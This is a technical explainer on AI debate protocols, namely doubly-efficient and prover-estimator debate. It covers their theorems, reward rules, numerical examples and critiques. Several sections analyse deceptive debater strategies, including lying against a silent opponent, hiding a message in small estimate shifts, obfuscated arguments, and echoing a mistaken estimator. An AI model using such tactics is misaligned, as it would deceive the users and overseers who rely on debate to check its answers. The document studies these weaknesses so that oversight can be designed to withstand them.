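If the oracle is consistent, honesty is a weakly dominant strategy for Alice when the true answer is "yes" and for Bob when it is "no", because that debater wins for certain by being honest, whatever the other does. Honesty was also weakly dominant for the unlimited debaters in recursive debate.

The debater with the false side loses to an honest opponent whether it concedes or lies, but lying wins if the opponent overlooks the wrong step. Honesty is therefore dominant for a debater only on questions where it has the true side, so it is never dominant for both debaters in the same debate. In equilibrium, the debater with the false side may lie, and the verdict is still right because its opponent exposes the lie.

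The honest debater's certain win also depends on the judge. If the judge gets the last question wrong at random one time in ten, the guarantee falls to 90%, and some trick may do better than honesty against a particular opponent. If the judge always gets certain questions wrong, a dishonest Bob can win whenever one of them appears in an honest transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong on some set of questions.

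### When human judgements vary

People often disagree about questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by drawing a person at random and asking for that person's judgement. The program's output therefore varies too, but it is "yes" more than two thirds of the time if the true answer is "yes" and less than one third of the time if it is "no".

Alice now states probabilities instead of results. At each step:

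1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit of the transcript is 1.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, which gives z.
3. The bit is 1 if z is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that p is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate at a step, the judge asks many people that step's question. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from p, and Alice wins otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides it. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If Bob stops the debate there, the judge asks many people to look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

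The two random numbers work as a coin toss that neither debater can rig. If they are 0.83 and 0.45, z is 0.28. One truly random number is enough to make z random, provided the other doesn't depend on it. The debaters question separate copies because a debater who heard the other number first could choose its own to get any z it liked.

Alice can only estimate the probabilities, and small errors might add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the program to be K-Lipschitz. For the true oracle O and any other oracle O′, the two probabilities that M outputs "yes" must satisfy

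|Pr[yes with O] − Pr[yes with O′]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any single question),

where the difference on a question is the difference in the probability that the oracle answers "yes". Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with a parity. If a program asks one random member of a group and outputs the answer, an error of one percentage point in everyone's probabilities moves the result by at most one point, so K only has to be slightly above 1. Now let the program ask 100 people and output whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If everyone's answer was certain and each now has a 1% chance of flipping, the output flips about 43% of the time, so K has to be more than 43.

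Under this condition, the theorem gives completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Most of the gap between 3/5 and certainty comes from the program itself, which may output "yes" only about two thirds of the time when "yes" is right. The proof subtracts 1/150 for small errors in Alice's estimates and allows twice for a 2% chance that sampling goes badly wrong:

(2/3 − 1/150) × 0.98² ≈ 0.634, which is above 3/5.

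| | Consistent judgements | Varying judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debaters' time** | T log T | K² T log T |
| **Judge's time** | l log T | K² + l log T |
| **Human judgements** | constant | K² |
| **Completeness** | 1 | 3/5 |
| **Soundness** | 0 | 2/5 |

The times and the numbers of judgements leave out constant factors, one of which is very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, a judge settling an objection needs 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million human judgements. This number doesn't grow with the length of the computation. But running the program directly takes at most T judgements, so the protocol saves human effort only for computations with more than about 20 million steps. A tighter analysis might lower this number.

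The theorem has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. It covers the protocol's correctness and how many questions each player asks the oracle, but no other running time or memory use. It takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so it does not check the coin toss between the debaters. Some constants differ between the paper and the Lean version, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean version.

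### An opponent who never objects

With varying judgements, the honest strategy has a security guarantee of 3/5 but is not dominant. A one-step program shows this. It asks one random person a yes-or-no question, to which 70% of people would say "yes", and outputs the answer. Alice's claim is true, since 70% is more than two thirds. If she honestly reports 0.7, she wins 70% of the time. Bob cannot lower this, because he can't bias the coin toss, and if he objects, the judge finds that her estimate is accurate.

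Now suppose she reports 1, which makes the bit 1 every time. If Bob never objects, she always wins. But if Bob is honest, he objects, the judge finds that only about 70% of people say "yes", and she loses.

| Alice's chance of winning | Bob never objects | Bob is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports 0.7** | 70% | about 70% |
| **Alice reports 1** | 100% | close to 0% |

The same trick works in a computation of any length. Alice can be honest until the last step and then report 1 for the final bit. Against a Bob who never objects, she wins every time, whether or not her claim is true, while an honest Alice wins only as often as the program outputs "yes".

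The guarantee still means that in any Nash equilibrium, the debater with the true side wins at least 3/5 of the time, because otherwise it would switch to the honest strategy. In an approximate equilibrium with a slack α of 0.1, this minimum falls to one half. The guarantee also doesn't imply that the debater's reports are exactly honest. In the one-step program, Alice can report 0.701 and win 70.1% of the time, because the judge ignores errors this small.

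*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers an Alice who uses this tolerance to send a hidden message. She shifts all her estimates slightly up or down, depending on the message. If the shift is below 1/2,400 (for K = 1), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's own chance of outputting "yes". The paper proposes letting Bob object to a steady drift over many steps as well as to a single bad estimate. Over a window of 10,000 steps, this catches shifts of 1/15,000, but the judge has to do more work.

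Bob's silence matters most after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the debate then continue without human feedback, and that users trust Alice's output as long as Bob points out no flaw. If Bob has stopped objecting, users who follow this rule will trust everything Alice produces.

### Repeating the debate

Repeating the debate and letting the majority of results decide makes a 60% guarantee much stronger. If the honest debater wins each of 101 debates with probability at least 0.6, it wins at least 51 of them with probability about 97.9%. Changing tactics between debates doesn't help an opponent if the debates are held one after another, because the guarantee covers every tactic in each debate.

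Honesty is then approximately dominant, because no trick can raise the chance of winning the majority by more than about two percentage points. But this holds only if the reward depends on who wins the majority. If Alice earns a point for each debate she wins, reporting 1 against a silent Bob in the one-step program earns her 101 points, compared with about 71 for honesty. Repetition also multiplies the number of human judgements the judge needs, which would reach about two billion if Bob objected in every debate.

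The newer protocol of Li and colleagues needs repetition only to catch lies. They call honesty dominant for both debaters, but they prove a stronger guarantee for Alice than for Bob. An honest Alice with a true claim always wins if she can answer the subclaims and the claim is not too sensitive to errors in them. If her claim is false, an honest Bob wins a single run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures this sensitivity and d is the number of levels.

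The paper's example is a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she lists as supporting it. Bob picks one of the listed papers at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie, so ρ is 4. Over three levels, his chance is at least 1/64. If Bob knew which papers she had misreported, he would do better by naming one, so picking at random is not a dominant strategy in a single run. But since an honest Alice never loses, one loss proves she lied. The judge can run about 190 debates, reject her claim at the first loss, and catch a lie at least 95% of the time.

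### Does the judge need two debaters?

The guarantees apply only if the debater on the true side plays the honest strategy. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) also call the honesty of one debater a strong assumption in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*

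The objection about ability is too strong for doubly-efficient debate, because the honest debater only has to be able to carry out the computation, even though the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. The objection about truthfulness is fair, because proving that an honest strategy exists does not show that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say only that if training succeeds, the result should be a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer.

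Classical methods let a weak verifier check the work of a single powerful prover, but they require a precise specification of the whole computation, so they fail if it depends on a black box such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient single-prover method works for all computations of this kind. If the result depends on every answer the black box gives, the verifier has to check them all.

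The method is therefore limited to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers is wrong. Suppose a false result requires at least 1% of the answers to be wrong. Checking 300 answers at random then finds a wrong one about 95% of the time, without an opponent having to point it out. A legal contract that depends on one comma is not robust, but a second debater, Bob, can help by pointing to the comma.

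Chiesa and colleagues replace the honest opponent with digital signatures. The oracle signs each answer, so the prover cannot make answers up, and the verifier can check a signature without asking the question again. This saves time for the verifier but not for the human judges, because someone has to give and sign every judgement the computation uses. In debate, by contrast, the models predict most of these judgements.

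### The price of writing everything out

The judge can decide a debate by reading very few bits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit the judge reads, including the bits with which Bob names a step. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads k bits one after another can look at only about 2ᵏ different positions across all possible values of those bits. For a million input bits, the minimum is 20, close to the 23 bits that suffice for a computation with about a million gates. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers the minimum by no more than 3 bits. It is an open question whether so few bits can suffice when the debaters' computing power is limited.

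In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters do most of the computation, because Alice has to write out the full argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay to the original work, argues that a checkable version of the argument should always exist, because human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, and it is widely believed that any computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can be far too much. If the checkable version takes the square of the original number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. The essay gives the example of a model that has learned fast rules of thumb during training, whose checkable argument might be as long as the entire training data.

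Li and colleagues make a similar point about claims that split into many subclaims. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the question with a single human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases. Their own protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ runs, which is 64 here if ρ is 4.

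The time limits also don't count the work of finding a solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to open-ended tasks, such as planning how to answer the caffeine question, justifying each part of the plan and carrying it out. Alice first states the plan, and the debaters then argue over the steps that check it. The theorem for this case assumes that an honest Alice already has a good plan. If one exists but she cannot find it, she may lose even though her claim is true.

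Recursion would avoid writing out the long version, but it makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Prover-estimator debate avoids them for a certain class of problems, but its guarantee is weaker.

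## Prover-estimator debate: the rules, the rewards and what is proved

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns each one a probability. Apart from a small reward for her initial answer, Alice is rewarded only if she can tell whether his probabilities are too high or too low.

The debate about 992,447 shows why this helps. When Alice splits her false claim into ten intervals, Bob knows that one of the ten new claims is false but not which. He therefore says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks an interval and bets that 90% is too low. If she can't locate the factor either, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten:

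9/10 × 1/10 − 1/10 × 9/10 = 0.

Alice gains nothing from the bet on average, whereas in ordinary recursive debate she won with the same lie 999 times in 1,000. With q subclaims, Bob's estimate for a true subclaim is off by only 1/q. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate in that round is off by at most about 1/q².

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented an early form of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, on the AI Alignment Forum. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the underlying paper to correct the main theorem's stability condition, which limits how sensitive an argument may be to small errors.

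### The rules, round by round

The designers first choose a rule for combining answers. It determines whether a claim is true, given the right answers to its q subclaims. The rule might be that most of the subclaims have to be true, or that all of them do. The designers also choose the number of levels d and a number ρ, which sets how fast the rewards grow. The revised rules then run as follows:

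1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no".
2. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
3. The judge draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
4. Round d starts with the original question as the current claim. Alice says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits it into q subclaims.
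5. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
6. The judge draws one combination with these probabilities and applies the combining rule. The result s is 1 if the current claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
7. If p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, Alice earns (s − p)/ρᵏ in round k if she said "too low" and (p − s)/ρᵏ if she said "too high". She earns nothing if she said "about right".
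8. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in round k − 1.
9. In round 0 the judge decides the current claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of s.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total, so the game is zero-sum. For ρ = 2 and d = 3, Alice can earn up to 1/16 for her answer, and then up to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 in the four rounds.

Step 7 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gave a claim an 80% chance of being true. Alice has to say whether that is too high or too low before she sees his probabilities for the subclaims. If those imply only 60%, she earns 0.2 times the stake on average if she said "too high" and loses as much if she said "too low". In the 2025 version, the judge had to assess this consistency in each round, while the revised rules settle it by a random draw.

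Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because separate probabilities don't capture how the subclaims are related. In the factoring example, if Bob gave each of the ten claims a probability of 90% and the judge treated them as independent, the judge would calculate a 35% chance that all ten are true, even though Bob knows the chance is zero.

In the last step, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence the judge examines, so Alice cannot tailor it to the dispute.

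### Stability and provability

An honest Alice can win her reward only if her argument is stable. Write z for the correct answers to the subclaims and z′ for a draw from Bob's probabilities. A decomposition is ρ-stable at a claim if, for every ε and every way of choosing the probabilities,

if Pr[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for each subclaim i, then Pr[z′ gives the wrong answer for the claim] ≤ ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues again use a majority of published papers as their example, this time on whether a drug works. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that it does. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on 100 of the 400. If he picks the 100 at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4, and the majority flips every time. An error of 1/4 in the subclaims becomes an error of 1 in the claim, so ρ = 4.

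Claims decided by closer votes are less stable. Li and colleagues consider a claim that 50 of 99 papers support, so a single mistaken paper changes the outcome. Bob can choose that paper at random, which puts his probability for each of the 50 off by only 1/50, and ρ = 50. A claim that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q. With five subclaims and a majority rule, ρ = 2 if at least four of the five have the same answer.

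The smallest possible ρ equals a quantity from the theory of computation called fractional block sensitivity. It is calculated from the sets of subclaims whose joint reversal would change the answer. Each set gets a weight, and the sets containing any one subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible sum of the weights. For example, when four of five subclaims are true, reversing any two of those four flips the majority. There are six such pairs, and each of the four subclaims belongs to three of them, so each pair can have weight 1/3, and the sum is 2. Bob can also use the weights to hide an error, by reversing each pair with a probability proportional to its weight.

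In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving described stability differently, requiring that errors below some size in the subclaims could not flip the main claim. In their example, 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. The revised definition cannot provide that improvement, because it lets Bob correlate his doubts. If he says there is a 10% chance that all the subclaims are false together, the main claim also has a 10% chance of being false. For the same reason, ρ is never below 1 if the answer depends on the subclaims at all. The revision therefore lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, and makes the rewards grow by the same factor from round to round.

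Alice's decomposition must also be provable, meaning that one of the strategies available to her correctly answers the original question and every subclaim that can come up. In the comments on the post, Irving explained that stability alone is too weak because there are algebraic ways to rewrite a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, and therefore a stable argument. Without provability, there would be no guarantee that Alice could evaluate the subclaims.

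### Why honesty pays if the argument is stable

An honest Alice gives the true answer and splits claims in a stable way. She says "too low" when the current claim is true and "too high" when it is false. She then picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth.

If Bob is honest as well, he gives the truth a probability of 1 throughout. Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start and nothing afterwards. The question is whether Bob can reduce this by lying. Let r = 1/ρ, let e_(d+1) be his error on the original question, and let e_k be his largest error on the subclaims in round k. Compared with honesty, he gains on average:

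- r^(d+1) × e_(d+1) at the start, because Alice's answer matches the draw less often;
- at most rᵏ × (ρ × e_k − e_(k+1)) in each round k from d down to 1;
- −e₁ in round 0, where the judge reveals the error that is left.

The second line follows from stability. Errors of e_k in the subclaims can shift the claim by at most ρ × e_k, so they can hide at most that much of his earlier error e_(k+1).

Since r × ρ = 1, the bound for round k equals r^(k−1) × e_k − rᵏ × e_(k+1). When the rounds are added up, each error cancels except the first and the last, which leaves e₁ − r^d × e_(d+1). The total is therefore

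r^(d+1) × e_(d+1) + e₁ − r^d × e_(d+1) − e₁ = (r^(d+1) − r^d) × e_(d+1).

This is negative whenever ρ is above 1 and Bob's first estimate is wrong, so lying leaves him worse off. The published proof writes the last term as a gain of e₀. That appears to be a slip, because the proof's stated total follows only if the term is a loss of e₁.

Suppose ρ = 2, d = 3 and the true answer is "yes", but Bob says it has no chance of being right. Alice then earns nothing at the start. Bob can hide his lie by spreading it over the subclaims. The table shows Alice's average earnings in two cases if he hides it as well as he can and then tells the truth from some round on. In the first case, four of five subclaims are true and the majority decides. In the second, the claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, so ρ is actually 10, but the designers have still set the rewards for ρ = 2.

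| Bob turns honest | Stake | Error left, majority of five | Alice earns | Error left, all ten needed | Alice earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in round 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| in round 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/40 |
| in round 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/100 | 1/200 |
| never | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

In the stable case, the stake doubles each time the error halves, so Bob loses 1/8 no matter when the lie is exposed, twice the 1/16 he would have lost by being honest. When the claim needs all ten subclaims, his error shrinks much faster than the stake grows, so he loses only 1/1,000.

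### Why lying earns almost nothing

For the case where Alice lies, Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalise the factoring example. Bob may be unable to work out the true answers, but he can choose probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth on average. Her bets on the direction of his errors then win and lose about equally.

The idea comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), which deals with predictions about individuals. Think of a predictor that gives each patient a chance of recovery. One list contains the real outcomes, and another contains outcomes drawn at random with the predicted chances. The predictor passes if none of a given family of tests can tell the lists apart by more than a small margin. In the debate version, the tests are small programs that may consult Alice's strategy. For every such test f, with scores between −1 and 1, Bob's probabilities must satisfy

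|average of f on the true answers − average of f on draws from Bob's probabilities| < δ.

The averages run over the questions in the training distribution, so Bob can still be badly wrong about a particular question.

To prove that such probabilities exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use online gradient descent, a method that corrects a guess step by step:

1. Start by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
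2. Look for a test that can tell these probabilities from the truth by at least δ.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that makes this test less successful, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

A standard bound on this method implies that it stops after at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections.

Nobody can run the procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof uses it only to show that a Bob of limited size can give suitable probabilities. Training would have to find such a Bob another way.

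Once Bob has such probabilities, two steps bound what Alice can earn from a consistency check. The first step replaces his draw for the subclaims with their true answers. This changes Alice's average reward by less than δ, because otherwise the reward itself would be a test that distinguishes the two. The subclaims now give the true answer to the current claim, so her reward depends only on how that answer differs from Bob's earlier probability. In the second step, she is again limited to δ, because she couldn't tell those two apart in the previous round either. She therefore earns less than 2δ in each round. The rest of her payoff comes from her initial answer, which earns about 1/ρ^(d+1) when right and about nothing when wrong.

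The construction gives Bob access to everything Alice can do, since each step of his computation may call her strategy. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob could also see Alice's reasoning or context. Irving expected a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

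Systematic errors by human judges are also a problem for Bob. Another commenter imagined judges who always find negatively worded claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks among them, so she could lead Bob to a point where he has to disagree with either the judge or his own earlier estimates. Irving called such biases a big issue. They could make even a complete check of every branch, without debate to shorten it, unsafe, though some protocols might be robust to certain kinds of error.

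### The two theorems, with numbers

The main theorem combines these arguments:

- **Completeness:** Suppose one of Alice's available strategies makes the decomposition provable on all but a share γ of questions, and the decomposition is also ρ-stable on all but a share γ. Then Alice has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against every Bob, however powerful, on all but at most 2γ of the questions.
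- **Soundness:** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a chosen margin.

The second theorem applies the first to equilibria. It assumes that, for a chosen tolerance ε, provability and stability each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. Then, in every α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice leads and α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), she answers a share of more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Alice has to lead because Bob's estimates depend on her strategy.

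For ρ = 2, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, honesty is worth 1/16, or 0.0625 per debate. The slack α has to be below 0.02/16 = 0.00125, and the theorem promises that Alice gives wrong answers less than 10% of the time. The 10% comes from comparing her payoff with what she could earn by being honest. If she is wrong on a share w of questions, she gives up w/16. The proof allows several small amounts that might compensate her:

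- 0.0025 for questions on which even the honest strategy may fail;
- 0.00125 for the margin η in the soundness bound;
- 0.0025 for the slack of the two players.

These add up to 0.00625, so w can be at most 0.00625 × 16 = 0.1.

The first allowance looks too small, because it in effect assumes that Alice loses at most 1 on a question where the honest strategy fails. Under the rules, she could lose 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.875 on such a question if her answers contradict each other at every level. Allowing for that raises the limit from 10% to about 14% in this example, which changes the constant but not the structure of the result.

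The conditions are still demanding, since stability and provability may each fail on only one question in 800. They are stricter for longer arguments. A computation of about a million steps splits into halves 20 times, and each claim needs both of its halves to be right, so ρ = 2 and d = 20. Honesty is then worth about 1/2,000,000, and with ε = 0.02 the slack α has to be below 1/100,000,000.

The designers can also use Alice's payoff to check whether training has worked. A high payoff shows success only if Bob plays at least as well as the one in the soundness theorem. Against such a Bob, if Alice averages 0.06 in the three-level example, she must be right on at least (0.06 − 0.00125) × 16 = 94% of questions. If she has found no stable way to argue for true answers, her payoff falls below the level that honesty should earn, and the designers can see that the debate has failed.

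All of this concerns averages over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was probably necessary, but they had no proof. Three months after the revision, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for every individual question.

### What the estimator has to compute

The size of Bob's computation in the soundness theorem is of the order of

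q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and the formula leaves out a constant factor. The exponential term arises because Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. In the three-level example with five subclaims and η = 0.00125, the formula gives about 10¹² × n, for a tree with only 125 claims at the bottom. With ten subclaims instead of five, it is 65,536 times as large. Alice could not present the 600 drug studies as 600 subclaims of a single claim, since the formula would then contain 2^1,800. She would have to make her case with a handful of subclaims.

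Brown-Cohen and Irving describe Bob as using computing power comparable to Alice's. This fits the theory's convention of treating the number of subclaims as a constant and measuring how the required computation grows with the length of the problem. The growth is modest only if the argument is quite stable. The equilibrium theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1), so the bound on computation grows with depth roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full tree grows as q^d. The bound therefore grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is smaller than q, a condition just met with five subclaims (q = 5) and ρ = 2.

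These are upper bounds from one method of proof, and a trained Bob might need far less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists removing one of the factors, or showing that the bound is tight, as an open problem.

The protocol does better on the number of debates that training needs. If Bob picked branches at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he would need about q^d debates to catch one flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful training signal. No protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. If the final questions are all different, the lower bound of 0.8 × q^d human judgements that Li and colleagues prove falls only to 0.8 × ρ^d for less sensitive claims, where ρ is the smallest sensitivity in the tree.

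### True claims without a stable argument

The soundness bound holds whether or not Alice's argument is stable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the protocol safe to use when nobody knows which arguments are stable. But an honest Alice can do badly if her argument is unstable. When a claim needs all ten subclaims, a Bob who denies the truth can hold her to 0.001, which is less than the 0.00125 that the theorem would allow an Alice who always lies.

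Beth Barnes, whose experiments with people had revealed the problem, made this objection in the comments on the 2025 post. She was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. A judge can always avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She had asked how to tell such arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

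One of those examples is the debate over whether RSA-2048 is prime, in which both sides' arguments fail if any step is wrong. Barnes thinks the two arguments differ because the debaters know enough mathematics to check a lemma quickly but have no information about which interval contains a factor. She would like a protocol that takes into account whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Prover-estimator debate treats the two sides alike because it takes into account only how sensitive the argument is.

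The 2026 revision does not remove this objection. Barnes had read the earlier stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors build up, such as a proof that needs every step. The revised definition allows these arguments with ρ = q, but the reward for honesty is then only 1/q^(d+1), which is no better than Bob could do by guessing branches in ordinary recursive debate.

Irving agreed with Barnes. He thought most later oversight experiments had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wanted larger datasets and more trials with people. Barnes favoured using well-trained judges who study each case in depth, and requiring very reliable answers instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline.

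Jacob Pfau also replied, asking why Barnes did not see the result as a substantial advance. He suggested that she might already have understood that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case other people would learn more from the theorem than she did. Or she might think that a proof that a suitable Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. Pfau expected language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to questions that are harder to check, even without debate. For Pfau, the value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make that transfer more reliable.

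The disagreement leaves open how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever the claims a person can judge have enough independent pieces of evidence. The proof uses John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. But someone has to establish that the pieces are independent, and it is unclear whether a judge shown three of them could tell. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. As a counterexample, she gave a model that learned to translate without supervision and may have no compact argument for its translations.

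Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most problems involve two kinds of claim, precise ones such as mathematical proofs and looser ones that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters could then prove the precise claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the others. Pfau proposed a test that falls between the two. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge doesn't see, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different but correct proof, so an honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau could not say what would count as independent evidence in this case.

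## Why honesty in prover-estimator debate depends on who commits first

The main theorem about prover-estimator debate makes different promises to the two players:

- **Completeness (∃A ∀B):** Alice has one honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob, on almost all questions.
- **Soundness (∀A ∃B):** for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her to c/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly.

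Alice has a single strategy that works against every strategy Bob could use, while Bob is only guaranteed a good reply to each of Alice's strategies, and that reply may depend on which one she uses. Li and colleagues, whose newer protocol gives Bob a single strategy as well, call this soundness condition for Bob "technically much weaker".

Alice's strategy comes first in both lines, so the two can be combined if Alice commits first. She can then compare strategies by her payoff after Bob replies. She gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, but at most 0.8/ρ^(d+1) plus the margin with a strategy that is wrong on a fifth of the questions. If Bob has to commit first, soundness no longer helps him, because he must choose his strategy before he knows Alice's.

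### Why Bob has to follow

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the order by how their proof finds the two strategies. An honest Alice gives correct answers, which she can do without knowing anything about Bob. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed.

To apply this construction to the factoring debate, suppose Alice again splits her false claim about 992,447 into ten intervals, but this time knows that the factor is between 601 and 700. Bob starts by giving each interval's claim a 90% chance of being true. He then runs a copy of Alice on these estimates and sees it pick 601–700 and call 90% too high. So he lowers that estimate, raises the others and runs the copy again, until its bets no longer win on average. Bob has located the flaw from Alice's choices, without factoring anything. If she doesn't know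 where the factor is, he learns nothing from her choices, but her bets don't win either. The proof uses the true answers to decide in advance which corrections Bob should make, so Bob only has to carry them out.

A single opening estimate from Bob could hold up against every Alice in the permitted set, because the questions come from the same distribution whoever plays, and the proof's method can protect an estimate against a whole family of tests at once. The number of corrections does not grow with the number of tests.

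The difficulty arises because Alice writes the subclaims. Suppose one subclaim is true and another is false, but neither player can tell which is which. If Alice raises them equally often, Bob can give both 50%, and her bets will win as often as they lose. But an Alice who raises only the false one and always calls that estimate too high wins half the stake every time, without knowing that the subclaim is false. Bob could memorise the answers to two subclaims, but a long question allows exponentially many, and a Bob of limited size cannot store a correction for each. He can correct only the estimates that matter against a particular Alice.

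### Agreeing with a stuck estimator

Honesty is dominant only if it is Alice's best strategy against every Bob, including a foolish one. A small example shows that it isn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss this example, but it follows directly from their rules.

Suppose ρ = 2 and d = 1, so Alice can earn up to 1/4 for her answer, 1/2 in round 1 and 1 in round 0. The true answer is "no", but Bob's probability for "yes" is fixed at 1. After that, he gives correct estimates for the subclaims.

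An honest Alice answers "no" and earns nothing at the start, because the judge's draw always comes out "yes". She then says Bob's estimate is too high, and earns 1/2 because his estimates for the subclaims imply "no". Bob makes no further mistakes, so her total is 1/2.

Suppose she now answers "yes" and changes nothing else. She earns 1/4 for agreeing with Bob and another 1/2 for calling the estimate she has just agreed with too high. She isn't penalized for contradicting herself, because her answer affects only the first reward and everything she does later concerns Bob's estimates.

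| Alice's payoff | Bob is stuck at first | Bob is honest throughout |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers "no" (true)** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Answers "yes" (false)** | 3/4 | 0 |

Honesty guarantees Alice 1/4 against both Bobs, as the completeness theorem implies, but lying gets her 1/4 more against the stuck Bob. This difference is the same whatever he does later, as long as his later estimates don't depend on her answer. The lie is also in the only message that the system's users care about.

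More generally, if Bob gives "yes" probability p, Alice earns p/ρ^(d+1) on average for answering "yes" and (1 − p)/ρ^(d+1) for answering "no". If she cannot influence Bob, her best answer is the one he thinks more likely. Her incentive to tell the truth is therefore indirect. Her later bets penalize Bob for being wrong, which gives him a reason to get his first estimate right. Once he does, agreeing with him means telling the truth. If Bob doesn't respond to his losses, his estimate may stay wrong, and Alice is then rewarded for repeating his mistakes.

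Forbidding the contradiction would not make honesty dominant. Under this rule, an Alice who has answered "yes" could not call a high estimate for "yes" too high. The theorem would still hold, since the honest strategy never contradicts itself, and against the stuck Bob lying would earn only 1/4 and honesty 1/2. But Bob's next estimates settle Alice's bet on the original question, and they may be wrong. Suppose "yes" requires two subclaims to be true, and one is false. Bob correctly gives "yes" probability 0, but then calls both subclaims true. An Alice who expects this can answer "yes", call 0 too low and earn 1/2. In the last round she picks the false subclaim and earns 1 more, for a total of 3/2. With the true answer she can earn at most 5/4.

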